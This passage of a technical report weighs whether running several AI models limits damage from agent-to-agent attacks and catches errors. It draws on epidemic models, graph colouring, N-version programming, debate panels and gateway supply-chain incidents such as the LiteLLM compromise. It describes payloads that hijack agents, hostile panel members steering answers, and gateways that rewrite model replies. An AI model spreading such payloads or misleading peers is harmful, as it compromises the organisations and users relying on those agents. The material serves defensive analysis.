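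The average success rate determines how fast an outbreak starts but not how many agents it eventually reaches. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, among large populations with the same average susceptibility, the outbreak is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. When susceptibility varies, the easiest targets tend to catch the infection first. Those still uninfected are then more resistant on average, so the outbreak slows sooner.

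The proof applies when each individual can be infected only once. Among agents, this would mean that whoever cleans an agent also fixes the weakness or disconnects the agent. Consider a population split evenly between Kimi-K2.5 and Minimax-M2.5, with contact and clearing rates that give a reproduction number of 2. Solving the standard equation for the final size of an epidemic, starting from very few infected agents, gives these results:

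| Population | Reproduction number | Agents eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| All on Kimi-K2.5 | 1.29 | 41% |
| Half on each model | 2.00 | 74% |
| All on an imaginary model of average resistance | 2.00 | 80% |
| All on Minimax-M2.5 | 2.71 | 92% |

The mixture does better than a uniform population of average resistance, as the theorem implies, but only by six percentage points. It does far worse than Kimi-K2.5 alone. It also does worse than keeping the two models in separate offices with no contact, where an outbreak in each would infect about two-thirds of all agents. Mixing is worse than separation because the vulnerable agents keep exposing the resistant ones.

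Mixing models helps more when they differ more in susceptibility. If half the agents were immune and the other half were twice as susceptible as average, the outbreak would infect 40% of the population, compared with 80% if every agent had average susceptibility. Using only the immune model would still be safer, so the benefit matters when a company has to run some vulnerable agents anyway, perhaps because the resistant model costs too much or does some tasks badly.

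Izyumtseva and colleagues also warn that the result depends on holding average susceptibility fixed. They point to earlier work in which a varied population could have a larger outbreak than a uniform one when the disease was not very contagious. In the same work, a uniform population always had the lowest chance of a large outbreak starting. Whether variation reduces outbreaks therefore depends on which populations are being compared.

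Mixing models can have a different effect when agents can catch a payload more than once. Jędrzejewski and Mendes (2026), in *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics*, modelled a repeatable infection in which the individuals that caught it most easily also recovered most slowly. When the infection spread slowly, a varied population ended up with more infected individuals than a uniform one with the same average, because the vulnerable individuals kept the infection going. When it spread fast, the uniform population had more. A company would create this combination of easy infection and slow recovery by running its weakest model in the department where nobody checks for infections.

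### Frequent small losses or rare total ones

So far this section has covered how far a given payload spreads. But a company choosing models does not know which of them will have a serious weakness. Suppose each model has a 10% chance per year of a fatal flaw, meaning that someone finds a text that takes over every agent on that model. The table compares a single model with two versions of an equal mixture of five models. In one version, the flaws are independent and each affects only one model. In the other, half of each model's 10% risk comes from a flaw that all five share.

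| | One model | Five models, independent flaws | Five models, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one agent | 10% | 41% | 28% |
| Chance of losing most agents | 10% | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| Chance of losing every agent | 10% | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| Average share of agents lost | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The average loss is the same in all three columns. With independent flaws, diversity cuts the company's chance of losing all its agents from one in ten to one in 100,000, but makes it four times as likely to lose at least some. Most of those losses are small. The company would lose exactly one-fifth of its agents in 33% of years and two-fifths in 7%.

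The last column shows how much the protection from diversity depends on models failing independently. A company that tested any two of these models would find many attacks that worked on one and not the other, so the pair would look fairly independent. Yet the chance of losing every agent falls only to 5%, and adding a sixth model, or even dozens more, would barely lower it further.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how the system fails. Some systems fail at the first breach. If every agent can read the customer database, one hijacked agent can leak all of it, and the attacker gains little from taking over the rest. The same is true if agents share a password store or can each send large payments alone. For these systems, the first row of the table is the relevant one, and using five models is about four times as dangerous as using one.

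Other systems fail only when most of their agents do. A customer-support service that loses a fifth of its agents answers more slowly but keeps working. A group of agents that decides by majority vote gives the right answer as long as most of them are uncompromised. In these systems, using five independent models instead of one cuts the chance of failure from 10% to less than 1%.

A company can sometimes turn the first kind of system into the second, for example by requiring two agents on different models to approve each payment. If the models' flaws are independent, the chance that an attacker can control both approvals falls from 10% to 1%. However, a flaw in either model can block payments, and the chance of that is 19%. *N-Variant Systems* applies a stricter version of this idea to ordinary software, but nobody can yet build language models with no weaknesses in common. A company therefore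 has to estimate the overlap from tests.

### Placing models with graph colouring

All the calculations so far assume that any agent can contact any other. In many populations, each agent deals with only a few colleagues, so it matters which agents run which model. Computer scientists treat this as a graph-colouring problem. Each agent is a point, a line joins each pair of agents that communicate, and each model is a colour. A proper colouring gives every pair of connected agents different colours.

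O'Donnell and Sethu (2004) applied this idea to computer networks in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*. They assumed that several interchangeable software packages already existed and asked how to distribute them so that an attacker who controlled one machine could not use the same attack on its neighbours. They tested several colouring methods for assigning the packages on a network reconstructed from their university's e-mail logs, and found that hybrids withstood attack better than any single method.

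Where the company places its models can strongly affect how far an outbreak spreads. Suppose it runs 12 agents on two models, arranged in a ring so that each agent exchanges messages only with the two beside it. A payload that works on only one of the models reaches a single agent on that model and spreads to every susceptible neighbour.

| Placement on a ring of 12 | Agents infected |
|---|---|
| All on one model | 12 |
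| Two blocks of six | 6 |
| Each agent's model chosen at random | 3 on average |
| Models alternate around the ring | 1 |

The last three rows use the same two models, and the two-block and alternating layouts use them in equal numbers. The blocks resemble Yunnan's single-variety fields, and the alternating ring resembles its mixed rows. Even random placement halves the loss compared with blocks. O'Donnell and Sethu (2005) found the same order on larger networks, including a map of internet routing. An attack had to be more infectious to spread when diverse software was placed at random, and more infectious still when an algorithm chose the placement.

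When every agent communicates with every other, placement makes no difference and only the number of agents on each model matters. In a fully connected group of six agents, a proper colouring needs six models because every agent is a neighbour of all the others. If the agents are split evenly between two models, a payload infects the three on one model wherever they sit. A folder that all agents can read and write makes any office a fully connected group, so a company that wants to benefit from placement must first restrict who can read what.

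Networks between these extremes need an intermediate number of models. Of Niu and colleagues' three test networks, the ring of six agents would need two models for a proper colouring, the network with four neighbours per agent would need three, and the fully connected network would need six.

Colouring protects only against payloads that fail on the other models. A nested payload that works on both models takes over all 12 agents on the alternating ring, and so does a message that carries a separate text for each model. Attackers can also target the procedure for assigning models. *Security through network-wide diversity assignment*, O'Donnell's doctoral thesis, reports a trade-off between how well an algorithm distributed the software and how well the algorithm itself withstood attack. Using several colouring algorithms at once made the system harder to attack.

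Removing links also slows an outbreak, and it works against every kind of payload, but agents use those links to check each other's answers. Niu and colleagues calculated that if each agent is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs answers from 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If false claims pass easily enough along each link, a network with that many links can't keep errors from multiplying. Agents that make the same mistakes would need even more links to reach that accuracy, or might never reach it.

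### Different models between teams

Most companies would find it impractical to ensure that linked agents always run different models, because agents' contacts change from task to task. An easier option is to use a different model only for the agents that connect groups. Suppose 40 agents work in four teams of ten, all running the same model, and all messages between teams pass through one coordinator per team. A payload that takes over any agent can eventually reach all 40. If the four coordinators run a second model on which the payload fails, it can infect at most nine agents, all in the team where it started.

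That change affects only a tenth of the agents. If the company instead gave the second model to four randomly chosen agents in a group of 40 that all contacted one another, the reproduction number would fall by just 10%. But a payload written for the coordinators' model could take over all four coordinators, and with them every connection between the teams. To prevent this, coordinators that communicate directly with each other would each need a different model.

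A company with one especially resistant model must also choose where to use it. Delmas and colleagues show that vaccinating well-chosen individuals can stop an infection with fewer doses than vaccinating people at random. In their example, people can infect only members of other groups, and the largest group contains half the population, the next a quarter, and so on. The best strategy is to start with the smallest groups, whose members have the most contacts. Finding the best set of points to protect in an arbitrary network is so computationally hard that researchers rely on approximate methods. Ranking agents by how many others read their work is a simple way to start.

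*Share-Borne AI Virus* supports such a ranking. The three assistants that infected the most others, 19, 16 and 12, were each the most widely read in their network. Widely read assistants infected more others but were not easier to infect. Among similarly active assistants, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually caught the payload. In the study's smaller networks, though, general measures such as connection density did not predict outbreak size, so a company would have to look at individual agents and files rather than the overall shape of its network.

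A resistant agent in a key position also has to stop the payload from travelling past it. In one run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first assistant to read an infected file resisted, but the file stayed in circulation and later infected three other assistants that read it. Those three and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. A coordinator on a different model therefore protects the next team only if it withholds the suspect file or writes a clean message instead of forwarding it, since the original still carries the payload even if the coordinator never obeyed it.

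## Whether different models catch one another's errors

A coordinator can withhold a suspect file only if it notices that something is wrong. Error-catching, the second benefit people expect from model diversity, also depends on noticing problems. Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s, with human programmers in place of models.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's answer on each input. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million, so the majority vote fails less than 1/300 as often as a single version.

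Two versions are enough if the system can stop safely when their results differ. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, cite Swedish railway signals that turned red whenever two programs produced different results. But if both programs make the same mistake, the signal stays green.

In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

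The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers did not prevent shared faults.

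About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing tends to remove individual slips and leave misconceptions that many people share. They did not blame the specification, which earlier use had cleared of ambiguities.

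Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program and concluded only that voting was less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. They had not argued that voting was useless.

### The same program written by AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 language models in place of the students. The models ran in five agent frameworks, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

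More than half of those programs, 27, made no mistakes in a million further tests. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 tests, when independence would predict 115. That is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with ten times in 1986. The lower ratio does not show that AI agents' mistakes are more independent than students', because one very faulty program failed 10,469 tests and would often have coincided with others by chance, which raises the prediction for the whole group. Among programs in a single language, failures coincided between 17.5 and 155 times as often as predicted.

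Geometry was again the main problem. Two of the program's 15 conditions require it to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method uses the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in several frameworks. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs from different frameworks, and in 87 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

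Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for the 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting the one very faulty program, which accounted for over half of all individual failures. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest failed an average of 416 tests, almost the same as the 419 on which programs in each language failed together. Voting therefore removed nearly all the individual mistakes but almost none of the shared ones.

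All 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests then passed all of the million tests, so a company that had used only Codex would not have needed a vote. But it could not have known this in advance without a correct program to compare them with, and voting is most useful when no such program exists.

### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Two agents can fail together without having any weakness in common, simply because some tasks are harder than others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for N-version programming. For a given task *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the author makes an error and *t*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that an error gets through is

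E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first part is the average error rate times the average miss rate, which is the value expected if errors and misses were independent. The second part, the covariance, is positive if tasks that are hard for the author also tend to be hard for the reviewer.

Suppose two agents handle 1,000 tasks, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard.

| Tasks | Chance that the author errs | Chance that the reviewer misses an error | Errors that get through |
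|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy tasks | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 hard tasks | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Prediction from average rates | 5.9% | 5.9% | 3.5 |

About 25 errors get through, seven times the number that the average rates predict. But we would also expect 25 errors on the hard tasks alone if the models erred independently within that group, so there is no sign of a common cause beyond difficulty. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the two models had the same blind spots. Raw counts of joint failures, including those in both missile experiments, therefore overstate how much the authors have in common.

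The right remedy depends on why an author model and its reviewer fail together. A reviewer that is a copy of the author probably struggles with much the same tasks. Replacing it with another model helps only if the replacement struggles with different tasks. If the reviewer is strongest where the author is weakest, the covariance between their failure rates across tasks is negative, and fewer errors get through than if the two failed independently. Ghanem credits this last point to Littlewood and Miller.

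To test a particular pair of models, Ghanem proposes that companies compare how often the reviewer misses the author's errors with how often it misses errors that someone else has planted. If it misses 30% of the author's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the reviewer is a poor match for that author. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as the real ones, or the ratio will again reflect differences in difficulty as well as shared blind spots.

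### How much language models' errors overlap

The missile experiments concern a single program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. They separated ordinary inputs from edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, so that a few hard cases would not dominate the results. On ordinary inputs, an average of 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 72% on edge cases. Difficulty probably still explains part of this, since some ordinary inputs are harder than others.

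The researchers also measured how much of the improvement possible with independent failures was achieved by voting, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Groups of five programs from at least two models scored 0.44, compared with 0.24 for five programs from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made only a small one.

Mixing models thus achieved nearly twice as much of the possible benefit, but the same-model groups were more reliable overall (0.94 compared with 0.91). This is probably because the strongest models passed the basic tests more often and so made up more of these groups. As in the worm outbreak calculations, using a good model can help more than using a variety of models.

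Exam questions allow a stricter test than programs, because researchers can see whether two models chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

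Models may choose the same wrong answer because they learned the same misconceptions or because the question writers included one especially tempting option. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since two good models would agree on the correct answer and the leaderboard would mark both wrong. Difficulty alone does not explain the agreement, because models that were guessing would spread their answers across the wrong options.

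On the larger leaderboard, agreement on errors was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about eight points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. Switching to another company's model may therefore catch fewer of the remaining errors as models improve.

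In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, by contrast, stronger models had more distinctive failures, and the least similar pair included GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the most fully correct programs. The results may differ because the researchers measured overlap differently. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed on the same inputs, even if their wrong outputs differed. A company should therefore measure overlap on its own kind of work rather than assume that either trend applies.

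### When one model judges another

Companies often use one model to mark another's work, and shared errors distort the marks. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by using strong models as judges, with each judge's answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

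*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* likewise found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A reviewer from another company avoids some of this bias, but one chosen only because it is different may be weaker than the author, in which case it will reject some good work.

Shared judgements can also make second opinions less useful. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so this comparison overstates the harm from shared errors.

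### An honest newcomer on a panel with a hostile member

In all these studies, the models worked separately. When agents discuss their answers, they can correct or mislead one another. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested this with panels of three agents that answered a question separately and then revised their answers over four more rounds. In some panels, the researchers told one agent to argue for a wrong answer.

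The table shows the share of correct answers that the panels lost. An answer counts as lost if every honest agent answered the question correctly at first and at least one of them answered it incorrectly by the end.

| Panel | Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | GPT-4.1, hard maths | GPT-4.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest agents on the same model | 13.6% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| Two honest agents and one hostile, all on the same model | 30.8% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
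| As above, but one honest agent runs GPT-OSS-120B | 6.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

Replacing one honest Llama agent cut losses from 31% to 6% and also helped in the other two settings. In both maths settings, the panel with the replacement agent did better than a panel with no hostile agent, so the replacement did more than cancel the attack.

The newcomer was probably also better at maths. In a separate comparison without the hostile Llama agent, the other Llama agents' accuracy rose from 44% to 70% after they read the newcomer's first answers, which suggests that it was right much more often than they were. The 6% figure also counts the newcomer as one of the two honest agents. Nilayam and colleagues did not test a stronger Llama model, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the newcomer's greater ability rather than from its being a different model.

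A newly added model can also be the attacker. When the researchers added GPT-OSS-120B to a panel of honest Llama agents, the Llama agents' final accuracy was 71% if the added agent was honest and 22% if it was hostile. Their accuracy was 42% when a third Llama agent was added instead. The quality of the hostile agent's argument seemed to matter little. In a test on GPT-4.1 panels, a wrong answer alone did roughly as much damage as one with an elaborate false derivation.

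### The break-even probability

Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely a newcomer would have to be to be hostile before adding it did more harm than good. Let the bonus be the improvement from an honest newcomer, the penalty the damage from a hostile one, and *q* the probability that the newcomer is hostile. Adding it helps on average if (1 − *q*) × bonus is greater than *q* × penalty. The two sides are equal when

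*q* = bonus / (bonus + penalty).

They measure both quantities by the share of answer changes that leave an agent with a wrong answer. For the Llama panel, the bonus was 53.9 percentage points and the penalty 0.9, so the break-even probability was 98.4%. On this measure, adding a stranger to the panel would be worthwhile unless the probability that it was hostile exceeded that figure.

That figure is misleading because 89% of the Llama agents' answer changes already ended in a wrong answer when they worked only with each other, so the share had little room to rise. A hostile newcomer did harm mainly by making the agents change their answers more often, from 12% of the time to 44%. The published final accuracies allow the same calculation on a more useful measure.

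| Panel | Published break-even | Accuracy gained with an honest newcomer | Accuracy lost with a hostile newcomer | Break-even by final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 98.4% | 29.3 points | 20.0 points | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 87.6% | 6.6 points | 0.3 points | 96% |
| Small Llama model, simpler maths | 76.5% | 3.6 points | 6.9 points | 34% |

If a company chooses its own second model and controls what the agent reads, the probability of hostile influence is probably well below even the lowest of these thresholds. The risk is greater for an agent that reads strangers' mail or comes from an outside marketplace. The formula also treats a lost correct answer as no worse than a missed correction. If hostile influence can trigger a payment or delete files, the acceptable probability is much lower.

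### Mixed groups that kept their blind spots

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, finding that mixing models brought no noticeable benefit. They studied groups of agents that wrote code, assessed job applicants or reviewed scientific papers over five rounds. Most groups ran a single model, but the researchers also tried mixed groups, citing a 2026 report by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team for the approach.

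In the coding task, one agent wrote a program and four others reviewed its security, efficiency, correctness and readability. Review cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among programs that the reviewers approved, some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round, including those that let an attacker send users to another website or write false entries in a log. Reviewers on several models missed the same kinds of flaw. The researchers tried all six ways of giving the writer one of three models and the reviewers another, and reviewers still approved programs with these flaws.

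In the hiring task, four agents scored job applicants. The researchers told one agent to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds, then removed the instruction. By then the other agents had adopted the bias, and it remained in their later scores. The bias also spread when each agent ran a different model. In the peer-review task, average scores for different research fields moved further apart as the discussion went on, whether the agents ran the same model or a mix of models.

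### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that their results do not contradict each other.

| | Nilayam and colleagues | Ganesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Maths and science questions with one right answer | Secure coding, hiring and peer review |
| Work of each agent | All answer the same question | Most assess work from a particular angle |
| Models | GPT-OSS-120B joins agents on Llama or GPT-4.1 | Mostly recent open models, in varying roles |
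| Measure | Correct answers lost during discussion | Flaws, bias and score gaps that persist or grow |

Whether different models catch one another's errors probably depends most on the kind of task. An agent that sees a correct proof can check it and change its answer for a good reason. An agent that scores an applicant 4 out of 5 has no proof to offer another agent that gives a 2, so the two may just move their scores closer together. A biased agent can then bias the group's scores, whichever model it runs. Secure coding falls between these cases, because whether code has a flaw is a matter of fact, but a reviewer has to think to look for it.

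The gap in ability between models may matter too. GPT-OSS-120B helped Llama-3.1-70B, which initially got 44% of answers right, far more than it helped GPT-4.1, which initially got 76% right. If the benefit comes mainly from working with a stronger model, mixing models of similar strength would bring little improvement, even if their errors differ somewhat.

The two studies also used measures that favour different conclusions. Nilayam and colleagues measured how much harm remained after adding the newcomer. Ganesh and colleagues mainly asked whether the harm persisted, which it can do in a mixed group even if mixing reduces it. They also treat growing agreement as one sign of trouble, although the Llama agents also converged when they adopted the newcomer's correct answers.

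Their coding measure can count an insecure program as approved even when the security reviewer caught the flaw. It counts a program as approved if the four reviewers' average score is at least 3 out of 5. If the security reviewer gives an insecure program a 1 and the other three give it a 4, the average is 3.25 and the program passes. A company that uses a different model to find security flaws would do better to let that model block a release than to average its score with the others.

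The researchers found these flaws with CodeQL, a program that checks code against fixed rules. Since CodeQL also defined what counted as a flaw, the study could not test whether CodeQL missed any. Still, CodeQL found flaws in programs that the model reviewers had approved. Ghanem says more generally that, for the kinds of fault they cover, such tools do not share a learned model's blind spots. For those faults, a program like CodeQL may be a better second check than another language model.

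### False claims in a mixed group

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, put six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max through five rounds of discussion on 1,317 factual questions. Without extra protection, false claims had a reproduction number of 1.08, so using three model families was not enough to make them die out.

The figure was 0.34 when nobody interfered and 1.21 when the researchers corrupted the agent that judged the answers. Under attack, it was 0.86 when agents passed messages around a ring, 1.13 when every agent could message every other, and 1.21 when a few well-connected agents linked the rest.

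Existing methods for detecting false statements lowered the overall figure of 1.08 to between 0.92 and 0.97. Jamshidi's full defence lowered it to 0.81. The defence gives less weight to unreliable agents, checks claims against outside sources, limits how claims spread and temporarily isolates agents that make too many false statements. Of the three parts that Jamshidi tested separately, checking claims against outside sources helped most, cutting the share of false claims from 11.8% to 8.9%.

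The study did not include a comparison group of six agents all running one model, so mixing models might have slowed the spread, made no difference or made it worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 92% of the time and GPT-5.3 78%, so six agents all running DeepSeek-V4-Pro would probably be a useful comparison.

### Choosing among several agents' answers

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied groups of agents that answer the same question separately and send their answers to a manager agent. The agents may run different models, and an attacker controls some of them. Attacks often succeeded when the manager simply summarised all the answers. In one test on news tasks, an attacker trying to cause any wrong answer succeeded 61% of the time without knowing the honest agents' answers, the manager's model or how the manager combined the answers.

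One defence compares the agents' answers by meaning and selects the one closest to a sufficiently large group of the others. It reduced attack success to nearly zero, even when the attacker knew how it worked. The method assumes that most agents are honest and that honest answers resemble each other more than they resemble hostile ones.

Using several models makes the first assumption safer if an attack works on only one of them. It could weaken the second, since honest agents on different models may solve the same task in different ways or word their answers differently. Like a simple vote, Wang and colleagues' rule can also select a wrong answer, because similar answers are not necessarily true. If two honest agents in a group of three both use the wrong circle, the rule is likely to select their answer over the correct one.

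## Software and ancestry that different models share

Comparing several agents' answers protects a company only if an attacker who controls one answer does not control the rest. But every model's answers usually pass through the same software. The agent framework assembles a request and sends it to a gateway, a program that forwards each request to the chosen model, which runs on a cloud company's machines. If the model's reply calls for an action, the framework uses a shared tool protocol to reach a tool that carries it out, and that tool may come from a public marketplace. An attacker who controls one of these parts can affect agents on every model.

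### Frameworks and marketplaces

The framework controls what an agent remembers and what it may do. An attacker who subverts it can make an infection survive a restart and use the agent's permissions. The choice of model still matters somewhat at this layer. In the OpenClaw worm tests, agents on Kimi-K2.5 often refused the harmful command even after saving the payload. Changing the framework also helped, but only until the researchers adapted the worm to the new one.

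A marketplace lets an attacker reach many offices with one upload. According to *MalTool* (2026), a malicious tool succeeds only if users install it, an agent selects it for a task, and its code does harm. The model influences only the selection. Once an agent calls the tool, the code runs the same way whichever model made the call. With skill packages that contain written instructions, the model also matters after selection, because the instructions work only if the model follows them.

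Getting a bad package listed seems to be easy. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the security company OX Security reports that it submitted a test package to 11 registries of agent tools and nine accepted it. The test measured how well the registries screen uploads, but not how many people would have installed the package.

### What a gateway can read and change

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a gateway handles a request. The agent's software sends the request with a key that the gateway issued. The gateway checks this key, picks an account with a model provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and passes back the reply. Every prompt, reply and tool result therefore passes through the gateway as readable text.

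An attacker at the gateway can also change what the agents do. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites one study that found malicious gateways in real use and another showing that a gateway can rewrite a model's reply before the agent acts on it. Even a model that refuses every injected instruction can't prevent this, because the attacker changes the reply after the model has written it. If the agent writes code, it runs the altered command with the developer's permissions.

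### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that lets software call many companies' models in a single format. On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, an attacker uploaded a poisoned version, 1.82.7, to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2*, the entry in the Python advisory database, lists no other affected versions.

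LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to an outside server, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports that 1.82.8 ran during installation, while 1.82.7 did nothing until the gateway component loaded.

The attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran on LiteLLM's code, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The build system did not fix which version of Trivy it used, so it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The attackers apparently took these passwords and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, without changing the source code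 on GitHub.

The accounts of its reach disagree.

| Source | Time available | Downloads of the poisoned versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The last row comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The two download counts work out to roughly 1,000 and 800 a minute, so most of the gap between them comes from the disputed duration. PyPI runs the index and imposed the quarantine, so its timing is more likely to be right. Neither figure is a count of victims, because automated systems can install the same package many times a day.

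Many people had LiteLLM installed without choosing it. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages that depend on it, 88% of which would have allowed a poisoned version to be installed. An engineer at FutureSearch discovered the attack after a laptop froze. According to the company, the code editor Cursor had started a tool server that installed LiteLLM as a dependency.

The stolen secrets still worked after the packages were removed. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, states that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

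LiteLLM replaced its credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant security team and paused releases. On 30 March it announced a clean version, 1.83.0, produced by a rebuilt system that keeps the build steps separate. Users of its official container image (a ready-made package of the whole gateway) were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components.

This attack worked without any language model following an instruction. A company that kept its keys for three providers on an infected gateway could have them all stolen at once, and replacing them would interrupt its agents, whichever model they used.

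### The gateway as the price of choice

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) lists avoiding dependence on one vendor and routing requests between models among the reasons companies use LiteLLM. A company that installs this gateway to avoid depending on one vendor can therefore create a new single point of failure in the gateway itself. But companies with one model also use gateways, to manage keys and spending, and a gateway makes it quicker to move every agent to a reserve model when the usual one fails. A company could instead connect to each provider directly, but it would then have several pieces of connecting software to keep secure.

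On 21 October, after the March repairs, LiteLLM's release system published another compromised version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to a master key that had been in a public repository since May and that led to the theft of three GitHub access tokens. The container images, which had been safe in March, also carried the compromised code.

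The security company SlowMist advised users to stay on LiteLLM 1.106.2, according to EconoTimes' *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (2026). But on 6 December, OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), a feed of newly published vulnerabilities, listed that version among those affected by a critical flaw that allows file reading without a login.

PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing a new release, but installing security fixes immediately. A three-day wait would have kept out both poisoned versions in March. Waiting works only if other people install new releases sooner and notice the problem.

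### The command-execution flaw in tool-protocol code

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and gave it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it, so agents built on rival companies' models often run the same connecting code.

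When a tool is on the same machine as the agent, the agent connects to it by starting a program. A configuration names the command, and Anthropic's shared code runs whatever command it receives. This is reasonable when the machine's owner wrote the configuration. But LiteLLM let its users submit configurations and passed on their commands without checking them, so a user with permission to add a tool could run any program on the machine hosting LiteLLM.

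The public register of vulnerabilities tracks this flaw as CVE-2026-30623. OX Security raised the underlying design with Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published its advisory on 15 April. MITRE published the official entry, *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), on 15 July.

Sources differ on whether an attacker needed a login to exploit LiteLLM. A score of 9.8 out of 10 attached to the official entry is based on no login being needed. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, say the attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key, and OX Security's own table is consistent with that. But requiring a key does not always keep attackers out. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports a scan of roughly 3,000 gateways on the public internet, in which nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key.

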